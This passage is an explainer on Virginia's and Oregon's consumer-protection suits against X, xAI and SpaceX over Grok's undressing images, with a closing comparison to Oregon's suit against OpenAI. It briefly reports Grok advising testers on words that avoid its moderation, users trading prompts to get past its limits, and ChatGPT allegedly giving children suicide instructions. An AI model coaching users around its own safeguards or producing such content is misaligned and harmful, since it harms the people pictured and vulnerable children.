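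## What must the states prove, and what could they win?

Virginia must prove that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards in connection with a consumer transaction. Oregon can win by proving something similar, or by proving that the companies acted unconscionably. Both states must also show that a violation was willful before a court can impose civil penalties, which are sums paid to the state without a criminal conviction. The maximum penalty per violation is ten times higher in Oregon, but the total depends mostly on how a court counts violations.

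| | Virginia | Oregon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the state show that someone lost money? | Apparently not | No |
| Must it show that someone relied on a statement? | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| What does "willful" mean? | The act doesn't define it | The company knew or should have known |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Maximum penalty per willful breach of an injunction | $5,000 | $25,000 |

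### Virginia's law

The Code of Virginia's *Virginia Consumer Protection Act* (1977) bars suppliers from a long list of deceptive practices "in connection with a consumer transaction". Consumer transactions include advertising, selling or licensing goods or services used mainly for personal, family or household purposes, or offering to sell or license them. Most people use a social network or a chatbot for personal reasons, so X and Grok should qualify.

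A supplier can be a seller or licensor that advertises or takes part in such transactions. X Corp. and xAI easily fit that description. It is less clear whether SpaceX, the parent company, was itself a supplier.

Accounts of Virginia's complaint describe the deception it alleges but don't give the numbers of the listed practices. The allegations match three items on the list:

- Item 5 covers misrepresenting the characteristics, uses or benefits of a product.
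- Item 6 covers misrepresenting its standard or quality.
- Item 14 is a catch-all for other deception, false promises and misrepresentation.

Virginia used the same three items against Meta in 2023, according to a court filing reproduced in HackerNoon's *Virginia Attorney General Targets Meta for Consumer Protection Violations* (2024). The claim that the companies concealed risks fits best under item 14, since the other two cover what a company represents about its product.

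To impose penalties, a court must find that the company "willfully" engaged in the practice, under the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-206. Civil penalties; attorney fees*, so a statement that merely turned out to be wrong isn't enough. For X's announcement of 14 January, the state would probably have to show that X knew people could still make the images elsewhere and expected readers to think otherwise. X can reply that it named the Grok account and promised nothing about the app.

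The state has an easier way to prove willfulness. According to a 2024 copy of the same section in the Code of Virginia, the attorney general can notify a company by certified mail that it is breaking the act. Continuing after the notice is prima facie evidence of willfulness, which is enough proof unless the company rebuts it. The January joint letter probably doesn't qualify as notice, because it was about other laws. A pre-suit notice in the autumn could qualify, but only for deception that continued after the companies received it.

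### Oregon's law

Oregon's three reported claims correspond to three provisions of the UTPA, all of which the state also used against Meta in 2023.

ORS 646.608(1)(e) prohibits a company from claiming that a product has characteristics, uses, benefits or qualities that it lacks, as the Meta filing on HackerNoon sets out. This is close to Virginia's item 5. Oregon can compare X's "zero tolerance" policy with what Grok produced to test whether the description was accurate.

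ORS 646.608(1)(t) requires a company to disclose a known material defect when it delivers the product, according to another part of the filing on HackerNoon. Oregon therefore has to show what xAI knew on a particular date, and the right date isn't obvious. Someone who downloaded the Grok app received it that day, but someone who joined X ten years ago may have "received" Grok's editing tools only when X added them in December. The later date would help Oregon, because xAI had more warnings by then.

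ORS 646.607(1) prohibits "any unconscionable tactic" in connection with selling, renting or disposing of goods or services, according to a briefing for the Oregon Legislature. The Legislature's *Chapter 646 — Trade Practices and Antitrust Regulation* gives examples, such as knowingly taking advantage of a customer's ignorance or letting a customer enter a deal that brings no material benefit. The list is open-ended, so releasing an image tool without adequate safeguards could also count. But the examples concern customers, so Oregon will have to persuade a judge that the law also covers harm to a woman who never used Grok, or concentrate on X users whom Grok exposed to abuse.

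Willfulness is much easier to prove in Oregon. Under the same chapter, a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was a violation. Rayfield could win penalties by showing that a reasonably careful company would have realized its assurances were misleading, even without an email in which an executive admits to lying. Oregon could still get an injunction without proving willfulness.

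### Does anyone have to have believed the companies?

A private person who sues under these laws must show a loss. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-204. Individual action for damages or penalty* offers actual damages or $500, whichever is greater, to someone who "suffers loss as the result of a violation". The Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 646.638* requires an "ascertainable loss of money or property" and sets minimum damages at $200. A humiliating picture may cause its subject no loss that a court can measure in dollars, so these requirements would defeat many claims over Grok.

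The attorneys general have an easier task. According to the Oregon briefing, the state doesn't have to show an ascertainable loss in a public enforcement case, or that the practice was "material" to consumers' decisions. The Oregon Supreme Court settled the second point in 2023, in a case about advertising for 5-hour Energy drinks. Two lower courts had ruled for the companies because the state hadn't proved that the alleged misrepresentations mattered to people's purchases. The Supreme Court reversed because it found no such requirement in the provisions at issue. Since Oregon doesn't have to show that a false statement would affect a purchase, it almost certainly doesn't need a witness who relied on one.

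Virginia's position rests more on the wording of its act. The section on private suits requires a loss, but the section on civil penalties requires only a willful violation. The natural reading is that the legislature deliberately spared the state from having to prove a loss. SpaceX could still argue that a statement has to mislead somebody before it counts as deception.

This matters because X announced its block on 14 January, after Grok had posted every image in CCDH's count. A victim would struggle to show that the announcement caused the harm, but the states can argue that it was misleading when X published it, regardless of who read it.

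### Users who paid nothing

Most people who use X don't pay for it, so the companies can argue that there was no consumer transaction. The text of Virginia's act weighs against that argument, because its definition of a consumer transaction includes advertising and licensing and doesn't mention a price.

The same Richmond court has already let Virginia sue over a free app. Judge Richard B. Campbell allowed the state's case against TikTok to proceed in October 2025, Insurance Journal reported. He let every count go ahead, according to *Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*, from the Virginia Attorney General's office. His ruling came before any evidence was presented and doesn't bind another judge, but it is the best available guide to how the court will treat Grok.

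The Court of Appeals of Indiana (2024) went further in another case against TikTok, holding that giving people access to content in exchange for their personal data was itself a consumer transaction under Indiana's law. Virginia could make the same argument about X, whose users supply data and attention instead of money.

Oregon has a more awkward precedent. In *Fowler v. Cooley* (2010), the state's Court of Appeals set a two-part test for whether people obtain goods or services for personal use. A substantial number of people must customarily purchase the thing for that purpose, and the person concerned must actually have done so, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes Annotations*. Read literally, the test excludes free users. Oregon can argue that the court was deciding what the product was for and had no reason to consider free services. An Oregon judge did allow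 some of the state's claims over TikTok's safety statements to proceed in June 2025, according to MLex.

If a court excluded free users, the cases would be narrower but would continue, because X also sold subscriptions. Virginia's complaint about the January paywall points to a group of people who certainly paid.

### People who were never customers

In a deception case, the people wronged are the users whom the companies told that the platform was safe. A woman whom Grok undressed in an image may not be one of them, because she may have had no account on X, seen none of its promises and bought nothing. What happened to her is evidence that the companies' statement was false.

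A Virginia ruling, *Marc Garvin v. LBAS, Inc* (Bernhard, 2025), helps a little. The trial court had dismissed Garvin's claim over a vehicle safety inspection because he had no contract with the company that did the inspection. The state's Court of Appeals held that this was a mistake, because the act requires only that the deception happened "in connection with" a consumer transaction. The opinion is unpublished, so other courts don't have to follow it.

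Under *Garvin*, the state doesn't have to match each false statement to a contract between the speaker and the person harmed, but it still needs a transaction. If a stranger saved a picture from a school website and uploaded it to Grok, the only transaction was between Grok and the stranger, who got what he wanted.

The states' best examples are X users who were also victims of the tool, such as Maddie, the student whose photograph strangers altered. But a case built around such people leaves out the children and adults who never joined X, and they had even less chance to protect themselves.

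Civil penalties don't go to the victims. Virginia's go to its Literary Fund, which supports public schools. Anyone who wants compensation for an image will probably have to sue privately, as Ashley St. Clair did.

### Why not use the laws on sexual images?

Neither attorney general appears to have explained the choice, but consumer law has large practical advantages.

Both states make it a crime to share intimate images without consent, but only if the person sharing them means to harm the person pictured. Virginia's law requires malice and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, and Oregon's requires an intent to harass, humiliate or injure. The stranger who asked Grok for the picture may have had such an intent, but by the states' account, xAI's usual motive was to attract users and make money.

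A criminal case would also require proof beyond a reasonable doubt for each image. Prosecutors would need to identify the people pictured and show that they had not consented, and a picture of a woman in a bikini might not be explicit enough to count. CSAM laws don't require proof about consent, since a child can't give it, but proving the age of someone in a fabricated picture is a problem. In a consumer case, the state only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, and a case based on one false statement about safeguards can cover images of every kind.

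Attorneys general also have strong investigative powers under consumer law. The *Virginia Consumer Protection Act* has a section on "civil investigative demands", which are orders to hand over information without a lawsuit, and Oregon's act has an equivalent. Local prosecutors bring most criminal cases in both states, but attorneys general are responsible for these consumer claims.

A claim about a company's own statements may also be easier to defend against Section 230, the federal law that shields companies from liability for content that other people supply. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state designed its case that way, targeting Meta's conduct instead of its users' posts.

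The drawback is that the most serious harm becomes secondary. A complete victory for Virginia would establish that the companies deceived consumers about Grok, but not that making a sexual picture of a real person without consent was unlawful in itself.

### How many violations?

Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation and says it will prove the number of violations at trial, Rankin reports. Oregon can ask for up to $25,000 per violation under state law (*ORS 646.642*). It claims more than $1 million in total in its complaint, according to Silverman. Forty violations at the maximum would reach $1 million. By contrast, Oregon claims $2.035 billion in its suit against OpenAI.

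The table below shows how much the method of counting violations matters. The counts are invented for illustration and are not estimates of what either state can prove.

| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Virginia maximum | Oregon maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each misleading statement | 10 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Each person who bought a subscription after a misleading statement | 10,000 | $25 million | $250 million |
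| Each account holder in the state | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

A $25,000 penalty would be negligible for SpaceX. A penalty of $2.5 billion would be about 5% of the cash it held at the end of September, and $25 billion would be nearly half.

No Virginia or Oregon ruling seems to settle how to count statements a company makes to everyone online. Counting by statement follows the wording most directly, because the unlawful act is the misrepresentation. The states can answer that X misled each user separately, and that a company shouldn't pay less per person because it reached more people at once. Jones seems to be preparing that argument when he speaks of "millions of Virginians" with accounts.

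The closest precedent is New Mexico's case against Meta, which went to a jury in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors found Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in unconscionable practices. They counted 37,500 violations of each of two provisions, according to Quartz. At the state's maximum of $5,000 each, the 75,000 violations came to $375 million. One juror said the violation count reflected the jury's estimate of how many New Mexico teenagers may have been affected.

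New Mexico had proposed a higher count of 208,000 monthly teenage users, a number it said came from Meta. At $5,000 per user for each of the two provisions, that produces the roughly $2 billion the state requested. So the jury did count people rather than statements, but only about 18% as many as the state proposed. If a Virginia court accepted 18% of the million account holders in the illustration, the maximum would fall from $2.5 billion to $450 million.

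Courts have also counted each copy of a message as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each marketing communication, such as a brochure. On X, the nearest equivalent might be each view of a misleading post by someone in the state, which X's records should show.

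None of these rulings binds Virginia or Oregon, and Meta said it would appeal. The New Mexico verdict also concerned teenagers whom Meta's products may have harmed, whereas most Virginians with an X account never had their photograph altered, and many probably never read about Grok's safeguards. A court seems unlikely to count every account as a violation unless the state can show that the assurances reached those people. The penalty amounts are also maximums, so a judge who accepts a high count can still set a much lower sum for each violation.

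### Refunds and costs

Both states seek disgorgement, which would make the companies give up money gained through the alleged violations. Their statutes seem to provide a narrower remedy. The Code of Virginia lets a court restore money to identifiable people from whom a company acquired it by an unlawful practice. Oregon's act similarly provides for returning money to people who were deprived of it.

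Subscription fees fit that wording. Advertising revenue doesn't, because advertisers paid it and the states don't claim to be suing for them. Any rise in SpaceX's value that came from Grok's popularity doesn't fit either. Subscribers also paid for things other than pictures, so a court would have to decide how much of each fee to return. The states may argue that judges have a broader power to strip a company of unlawful profits. Unless that argument succeeds, disgorgement could mean only partial refunds for subscribers.

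Virginia can also recover attorney fees, plus its investigation expenses up to $1,000 per violation. Oregon is asking for attorney fees too.

### What could a court order Grok to do?

Both states want a permanent injunction, a court order that the companies must obey from then on. For people who worry about their own photographs, the injunction matters more than the penalties. What it could require depends on which claim succeeds.

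If only the deception claims succeed, the companies could comply by changing either the product or their promises. X could strengthen Grok's filters until "zero tolerance" is accurate, or delete the phrase. A judge could reasonably require the companies to have test results before they advertise a safeguard, and to say whether it covers the account, the chatbot inside X, the website and the app. Such an order would prevent a repeat of January's confusion but wouldn't by itself stop Grok from generating images that undress people.

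Oregon's unconscionability claim offers a better route to changes in the product, because the alleged wrong is supplying Grok without adequate safeguards. Oregon's act also lets a court make orders that are necessary to ensure the unlawful practice stops. Such an order might require xAI's successor to:

- refuse to turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a nude or sexual image or video;
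- check the finished picture as well as the request, in every version of Grok;
- let X users block Grok from editing their photographs, as the attorneys general asked in January;
- pay an outside group to test Grok after each major update and report the results to the court.

The hardest part would be setting the standard. A total ban is simple to write, and the Amsterdam court imposed one in March, but no filter catches everything. A judge could instead set a maximum failure rate, which would be easier to enforce but would mean accepting some abuse. At one failure in 10,000, a million attempts would still produce 100 images.

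The penalties for breaking an injunction reduce this problem because they also depend on willfulness. The Oregon Revised Statutes allow penalties of up to $25,000 for each willful violation of an injunction. A company would probably pay nothing for an isolated miss by a well-run filter, but the penalties could add up quickly if it left a known loophole open.

New Mexico's case against Meta shows that a court can supervise a technology company in some detail. After the jury's verdict, a judge ordered five years of changes at Meta, including stronger protections against sexual exploitation, clear warnings about risks and public compliance reports twice a year. The judge also ordered $567 million for young people's mental health. But those orders rested on a separate public nuisance claim that Meta's platforms were a continuing danger to the community. Virginia and Oregon are not reported to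 have made such a claim, so their judges may feel less free to order changes to a product. Even in New Mexico, the judge declined to impose the strictest age checks, leaving that choice to the legislature.

An order from either state might still protect people elsewhere. Grok can't determine from a photograph whether the person in it lives in Oregon, and the person uploading it could be anywhere. The companies could try to limit the safeguards to users in one state, but if the order protected Oregonians wherever the request came from, they could reliably comply only by applying the safeguards to everyone.

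## How do the companies answer, and which defenses are open to them?

So far, the companies have publicly blamed users. On 23 November 2026, the day the states announced their suits, X's safety team posted a statement that a SpaceXSI spokesperson also emailed to Newsweek. As Silverman quotes it, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", "whether real or AI-generated", and said that neither such content nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place on X or in Grok. It accused the people who tried to make this material of "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and going to great lengths to get around its safeguards.

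The company also said it had "acted promptly to tighten its protections" after "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok Imagine earlier in the year. It said classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, screen every request before Grok makes an image and check every output afterward. It said it also acts against offenders' accounts and notifies law enforcement.

As Jones points out, the post did not directly address the lawsuits. The states mainly accuse the companies of misdescribing their safeguards, and the company did not defend anything X or xAI had said about those safeguards in January. The word "promptly" is also debatable, because X announced its block on undressing real people 16 days after easy editing arrived on the platform, too late to prevent any of the images in CCDH's estimate.

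Posting the statement also carried a legal risk. On the day two states sued over allegedly false assurances, the company gave the public new assurances, including that its protections "are designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people. The wording is careful, since "designed to" allows for failures and a bikini picture isn't explicit. But if investigators can still get Grok to undress people in images, the states could try to add the statement to their complaints.

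In Virginia a defendant generally has 21 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and in Oregon 30, so formal answers weren't yet due in early December. On 2 December Popular AI described the claims in both cases as unresolved and still gave the November statement as the company's position.

xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's attorney general is the best guide to what the company may argue in court. In May, the state banned AI tools that "nudify" people by realistically adding intimate parts that the original photograph didn't show. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

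| Defense | In the 23 November statement? | Used elsewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users caused the harm | Yes | Yes, by xAI against Minnesota |
| Section 230 | No | Yes, by X against a Minnesota law on election deepfakes |
| First Amendment | No | Yes, by xAI against Minnesota and Colorado |
| Safety claims were only opinion or aspiration | No | Partly, when the companies told the Amsterdam court that nobody could guarantee 100% compliance |
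| The court has no power over SpaceX | No | Not known, though xAI has tried to move private suits to Texas |
| Federal limits on state AI regulation | No | Yes, by the US Justice Department in support of xAI |

### Did users cause the harm?

xAI has already gone to court on this theory. In July it sued a Grok user accused of making CSAM with the chatbot, a step that Harrison Dupré calls the first of its kind. It also complained that Minnesota's law could hold a provider responsible for images its users create even when safeguards are in place, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

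In a lawsuit over an injury, blaming someone else's crime can be a defense. It is much weaker against a claim of deception, which depends on whether the company described its product truthfully. A company that falsely advertises its product as secure can't answer that claim by pointing out that someone broke the law by misusing it.

The company's account also fits only some of the facts. Virginia itself alleges that some users worked around safeguards by trading prompts for getting past Grok's limits. But the strangers who altered Maddie's photograph made direct requests, and so did the Reuters reporters, usually with success. According to Jones, Grok's responses in Virginia's tests included advice to avoid the words that triggered its moderation. The company's logs could show what share of the sexual images came from disguised requests or followed a refusal, and therefore how much of what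 happened its account explains.

The claim that users were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" has a further difficulty. In August a federal judge in California ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens don't give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports. That dispute concerned a clause on where users can sue, and nobody needs to read the terms to know that sexual images of children are forbidden. The ruling matters more for the bikini pictures, which a user could easily have thought the product allowed, since Musk was posting one of himself.

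Blaming users may help the companies most when a court considers penalties. A record of quick fixes, suspended accounts and useful reports to police would make it harder for Virginia to prove willful deception. Oregon's allegation that investigators could initially act on fewer than a tenth of xAI's reports would weaken that record.

Judge Donovan Frank, who is hearing the Minnesota case, has taken the state's view seriously. He described the ban as based on the state's conclusion that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough", according to Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026).

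### Does Section 230 cover an image that Grok made?

Section 230 covers content that other people supply, so it usually protects X when a user uploads a fake nude made elsewhere. That defense is harder to make for Grok's pictures because the companies' own model made them.

The statute protects a service against claims over information from "another information content provider". It defines a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The companies can argue that users supplied the photograph and the instruction, which would make Grok a tool like photo-editing software. The states can reply that the photograph showed a dressed woman and that Grok generated everything that made the result sexual. More than one party can develop the same content, so the user's contribution doesn't rule out xAI's responsibility.

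The states seem to have the better argument. Ron Wyden, the Oregon senator who co-wrote Section 230, has said that it doesn't protect what generative AI produces, although a court need not accept a legislator's later view. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 as a defense in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over the death of her son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed.

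Platforms have done better when users made the content. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez in California relied on Section 230 to strike down a law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. X, one of the challengers, has also challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law, and a federal judge there let its Section 230 claim proceed while putting the constitutional issues on hold, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*. Neither case concerned pictures that X's own business had generated.

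X Corp. may have a narrower argument. Because a separate sister company developed Grok, X Corp. could say that the pictures came from "another" provider. The states would answer that X built the editing button into its own site and that the pictures appeared under an account the business itself ran. X Corp. has a stronger defense against claims that it left images up after somebody had flagged them, because decisions about removing posts are close to the center of what Section 230 protects.

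### Why might a deception claim survive?

Calling a claim "deception" doesn't automatically get it past Section 230. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that on 28 September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action against Google. The suit alleged that Google falsely advertised its Play Store as safe while allowing many cryptocurrency scam apps. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs file a new complaint. SpaceX will probably cite this ruling. X also told people that it protected them, and the companies can argue that both cases are really about harmful content.

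A more specific promise led to a different result in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the case in 2024. Yolo ran an anonymous messaging app and told users that it would unmask and ban people who sent harassing messages. The court held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that Yolo had misrepresented what it would do. The claim rested on that promise, and Yolo could have avoided liability by promising less, without removing any messages. But the court rejected the claims that anonymous messaging was a defective design.

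The same reasoning explains why a deception claim over Grok might succeed where a claim about content would fail, since a duty not to mislead customers doesn't govern which pictures X carries. X's announcement of technical measures on the Grok account looks similar to Yolo's promise because it was a factual statement about what X had done. A vague assurance that a platform is safe looks more like Google's.

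Oregon claims that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unconscionable. This claim is more vulnerable because it resembles the design claims that failed in *Yolo*. Oregon can argue that its case is different because Grok made the images, whereas Yolo's users wrote the messages. Neither ruling binds a state judge in Richmond or Portland, and New Mexico's similar case against Meta did get past this stage.

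### Could the First Amendment protect Grok's images?

xAI has been quick to use the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, against state AI laws. In April it sued Colorado's attorney general over that state's AI Act. It called the act "an effort to embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026).

The Minnesota case is much closer to the facts here. Minnesota's law lets the attorney general seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets somebody use its service to nudify an image. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), xAI says the law has "no safe harbor" and imposes strict liability, meaning the state doesn't have to prove the company knew or was careless.

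Some people with no sympathy for the company agree with it. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law, calls the statute "pretty clearly unconstitutional" in Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026). He mainly objects that it isn't limited to images made without consent, so it could apply even to someone who edits a picture of themselves. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts normally ask whether it uses the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Masnick writes that in 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld an older state law on sharing private sexual images because the legislature had kept it narrow and included exemptions.

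The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the ban but opposed the final one. It considers "creating the technology to alter or 'nudify' photos of identifiable people" protected, though it acknowledges the harm to the people pictured. It wanted remedies more like those for defamation.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any free-speech interest belongs to the users, not to xAI. It also argued that xAI had challenged the whole law without showing that the law's unconstitutional applications outweighed its legitimate ones.

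Frank has twice refused to block the law, on 31 July and 4 September. He relied on xAI's delay of nearly three months, the lack of irreparable harm and the public interest, and he left the free-speech question for later. In February, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, likewise refused to block the state's election-deepfake law but let that challenge continue, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). These rulings are wins for the state, but they give little indication of whether a ban on nudifying tools is constitutional.

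Other judges have ruled on the speech question itself, without agreeing:

- In California, Mendez struck down a law requiring labels on altered campaign material, on First Amendment grounds, Haynes Boone reports. The state has appealed.
- In Arkansas, Judge Timothy Brooks blocked a law against algorithms and design features that could cause users to harm themselves or buy drugs. He found that it "clearly" imposed content-based restrictions, according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Petitions To Reinstate Restrictions On Social Media Algorithms*. Arkansas has appealed, arguing that the law regulates conduct.
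- In *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, the judge declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech at all.

Virginia's case mostly avoids this fight because the state wants a court to judge the companies' descriptions of their product, not Grok's pictures, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The companies could say that X's January post was a contribution to a public controversy, not an advertisement, and that the US Supreme Court has refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected. That seems a hard argument to win, since X was telling its users what its own product would no longer do.

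Oregon's unconscionability claim is closer to the laws that judges have blocked. If Oregon wins an order against particular kinds of images, the companies will call it a content restriction, much as the Arkansas judge treated design rules as content restrictions. Oregon could avoid Masnick's main objection by limiting the order to images of real people who have not consented. Masnick and the ACLU criticized a statute, not these two suits, and neither objected to punishing a company for lying about its safeguards.

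The next important ruling may come from the Eighth Circuit, which is reviewing the Minnesota law. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, writes that the review may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. A ruling that strict liability is unconstitutional would have little effect on Virginia's request for penalties, because the state must already show willfulness to get them. Oregon only has to show that the company should have known, and that standard would look more vulnerable, at least for the claim about the product itself. Neither state is in the Eighth Circuit, though, so their courts could decline to follow its ruling.

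### Were the safety claims only opinion or aspiration?

Courts often excuse vague praise that no sensible customer would take literally, such as "the best coffee in town". Because most people know that no filter is perfect, the companies could argue that "zero tolerance" expressed an attitude toward abuse and that Musk's remark about Grok's operating principle described a goal.

How well this defense works depends on the wording of the statement. Whether X had "implemented technological measures" on the Grok account by 14 January is a yes-or-no question of fact. "Zero tolerance" is vaguer, but it implies that the company acts whenever it learns of a violation, and the states can test that against X's removal records. Baltimore's claim is riskier. According to Insurance Journal, its suit attacks the promotion of Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, and "safe" is the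 sort of word that defendants call opinion.

The New Mexico verdict against Meta and the Oregon ruling on TikTok's safety statements are somewhat encouraging for the states. But the Oregon judge allowed only some of the claims to proceed, so Virginia and Oregon would be wise to lead with the companies' most specific promises.

### Can a state court judge SpaceX?

A court can rule against an out-of-state company only if the company and the claim are sufficiently connected to the state. X Corp. and the two former xAI companies will struggle to deny that connection, because they offer their services to people in both states and sell subscriptions to some of them. In April 2025, in *Briskin v. Shopify*, the Ninth Circuit held that California courts could hear a claim against an online payments company that had allegedly taken data from a Californian's phone, even though the company treated Californians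 the same as everyone else.

SpaceX has a better argument, because owning a company that does business in Oregon doesn't by itself give an Oregon court jurisdiction over the parent. SpaceX sells its Starlink internet service in both states, but these suits don't arise from Starlink. The states would have to show that SpaceX itself took part in the conduct, or that it ran the subsidiaries as if they weren't separate companies. That looks very difficult for December and January, because SpaceX did not yet own xAI. It gets easier for later months, especially if SpaceX executives made decisions about Grok's safeguards.

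Dropping SpaceX wouldn't end either case, because the companies that built Grok and ran X would still be defendants. But the states might find it harder to collect a large penalty, and a court order would not bind the parent company directly.

The companies may also want a different court. *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that Baltimore's suit moved to federal court in May. Moving the states' suits there would be harder. A city counts as a citizen of its state, so its dispute with an out-of-state company can qualify for federal court on that basis alone, but a state isn't a citizen of any state. Nor can a defendant move a case simply because it plans to raise a federal defense such as Section 230. Unless the companies find a federal issue in the states' own claims, state judges in Richmond and Portland will decide these defenses first.

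Texas is an even less likely destination. X's terms have directed users' lawsuits to the Northern District of Texas since November 2024, although its headquarters are outside that district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the choice "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI told a California judge that three plaintiffs in the proposed class action had accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on update notices. It also asked the judge to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings.

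On 28 September the judge refused to pause or transfer the suit, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. KQED reports that three other judges in the same district had enforced X's Texas clause, so the outcome was uncertain. The states are in a stronger position than the plaintiffs because they never accepted X's terms. The companies might still ask for a pause if prosecutors were pursuing users over the same images.

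### Can Washington stop the states?

In the Minnesota case, the Trump administration's Justice Department filed a statement that largely backed xAI's free-speech arguments and relied on an executive order aimed at restricting state AI regulation, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The statement also argued that Minnesota had gone much further than federal law and could stifle AI, Klasfeld reports. The department could file similar statements in state courts in Virginia and Oregon.

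An executive order can't by itself cancel a state statute. Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, or when the two conflict. The companies could argue that the Take It Down Act, with its 48-hour removal rule, bars states from regulating in this area. But the states aren't trying to enforce a removal deadline, and a company can follow that rule while describing its safeguards honestly.

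Virginia and Oregon also have an advantage over Minnesota because they are suing under consumer protection statutes from the 1970s, which cover car dealers as well as chatbots, rather than under AI laws. Congress could still pass a law limiting state action on AI, and whether these suits survived would depend on its wording. A ban on state "AI regulation" might not affect them. But if Congress barred states from enforcing any law against an AI developer over its model's output, that could threaten Oregon's claim about the product and perhaps parts of Virginia's case.

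The companies would probably tell Congress or a judge that they can't run one product under fifty sets of rules. That argument is harder to make because, according to eWeek, Grok's image tools had already changed for Minnesota users by the time Frank considered the injunction.

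## How does Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI compare?

Oregon sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 17 November 2026, six days before it sued over Grok. It filed both suits in Multnomah County Circuit Court under the Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA). Both make the same basic accusation, that the company told the public its product was safer than it was. As in the Grok case, the claims in the complaint are allegations until a court rules on them.

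The OpenAI case probably fits consumer law better, because the children in it were using ChatGPT themselves, while many of the people in Grok's pictures had never used Grok. But the harm is harder to measure because ChatGPT conversations are private, whereas Grok's account posted its pictures in public, where researchers could count them.

### The claims about ChatGPT

Attorney General Dan Rayfield accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children and marketing it to them while knowing it lacked the guardrails to protect them, according to *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The story, by Oregon's public broadcaster OPB, covers the state's 53-page complaint.

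In *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice alleges that ChatGPT exposes children to harmful messages about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and that it has given children instructions for suicide and written suicide notes. It also alleges that the chatbot's human-like manner makes children emotionally dependent on it, and that its conversations "have precipitated youth suicides".

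That last claim is much harder to prove than the others. A tester with a simulated child's account can show that ChatGPT produces harmful messages, but not that one caused a death. Oregon may not need to prove causation to win on deception. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for a 13-year-old, and ChatGPT readily gives a 13-year-old dangerous advice, that assurance was wrong whether or not anybody acted on the advice.

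OpenAI accepts users from age 13 if a parent or guardian consents. Oregon alleges that the company often fails to confirm this consent, OPB reports. In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls. Oregon says young users can easily get around those protections.

The state's evidence for this comes partly from Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that also tested Grok. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work*, describes several findings:

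- Accounts registered to adults did not reliably switch to the teen protections, even when testers explicitly told ChatGPT that they were 13.
- Parents can link their account to their child's, but a teenager can use ChatGPT without this link, and then the safety alerts may never reach a parent.
- More than a dozen newly linked accounts at first produced no alerts. Accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics did produce some.

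The last finding is milder than Oregon's allegation, as summarized by OPB, that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health. The alerts seem to have worked some of the time. A parent would still have good reason to feel misled, since a child in crisis may not have weeks of earlier conversations for the system to use.

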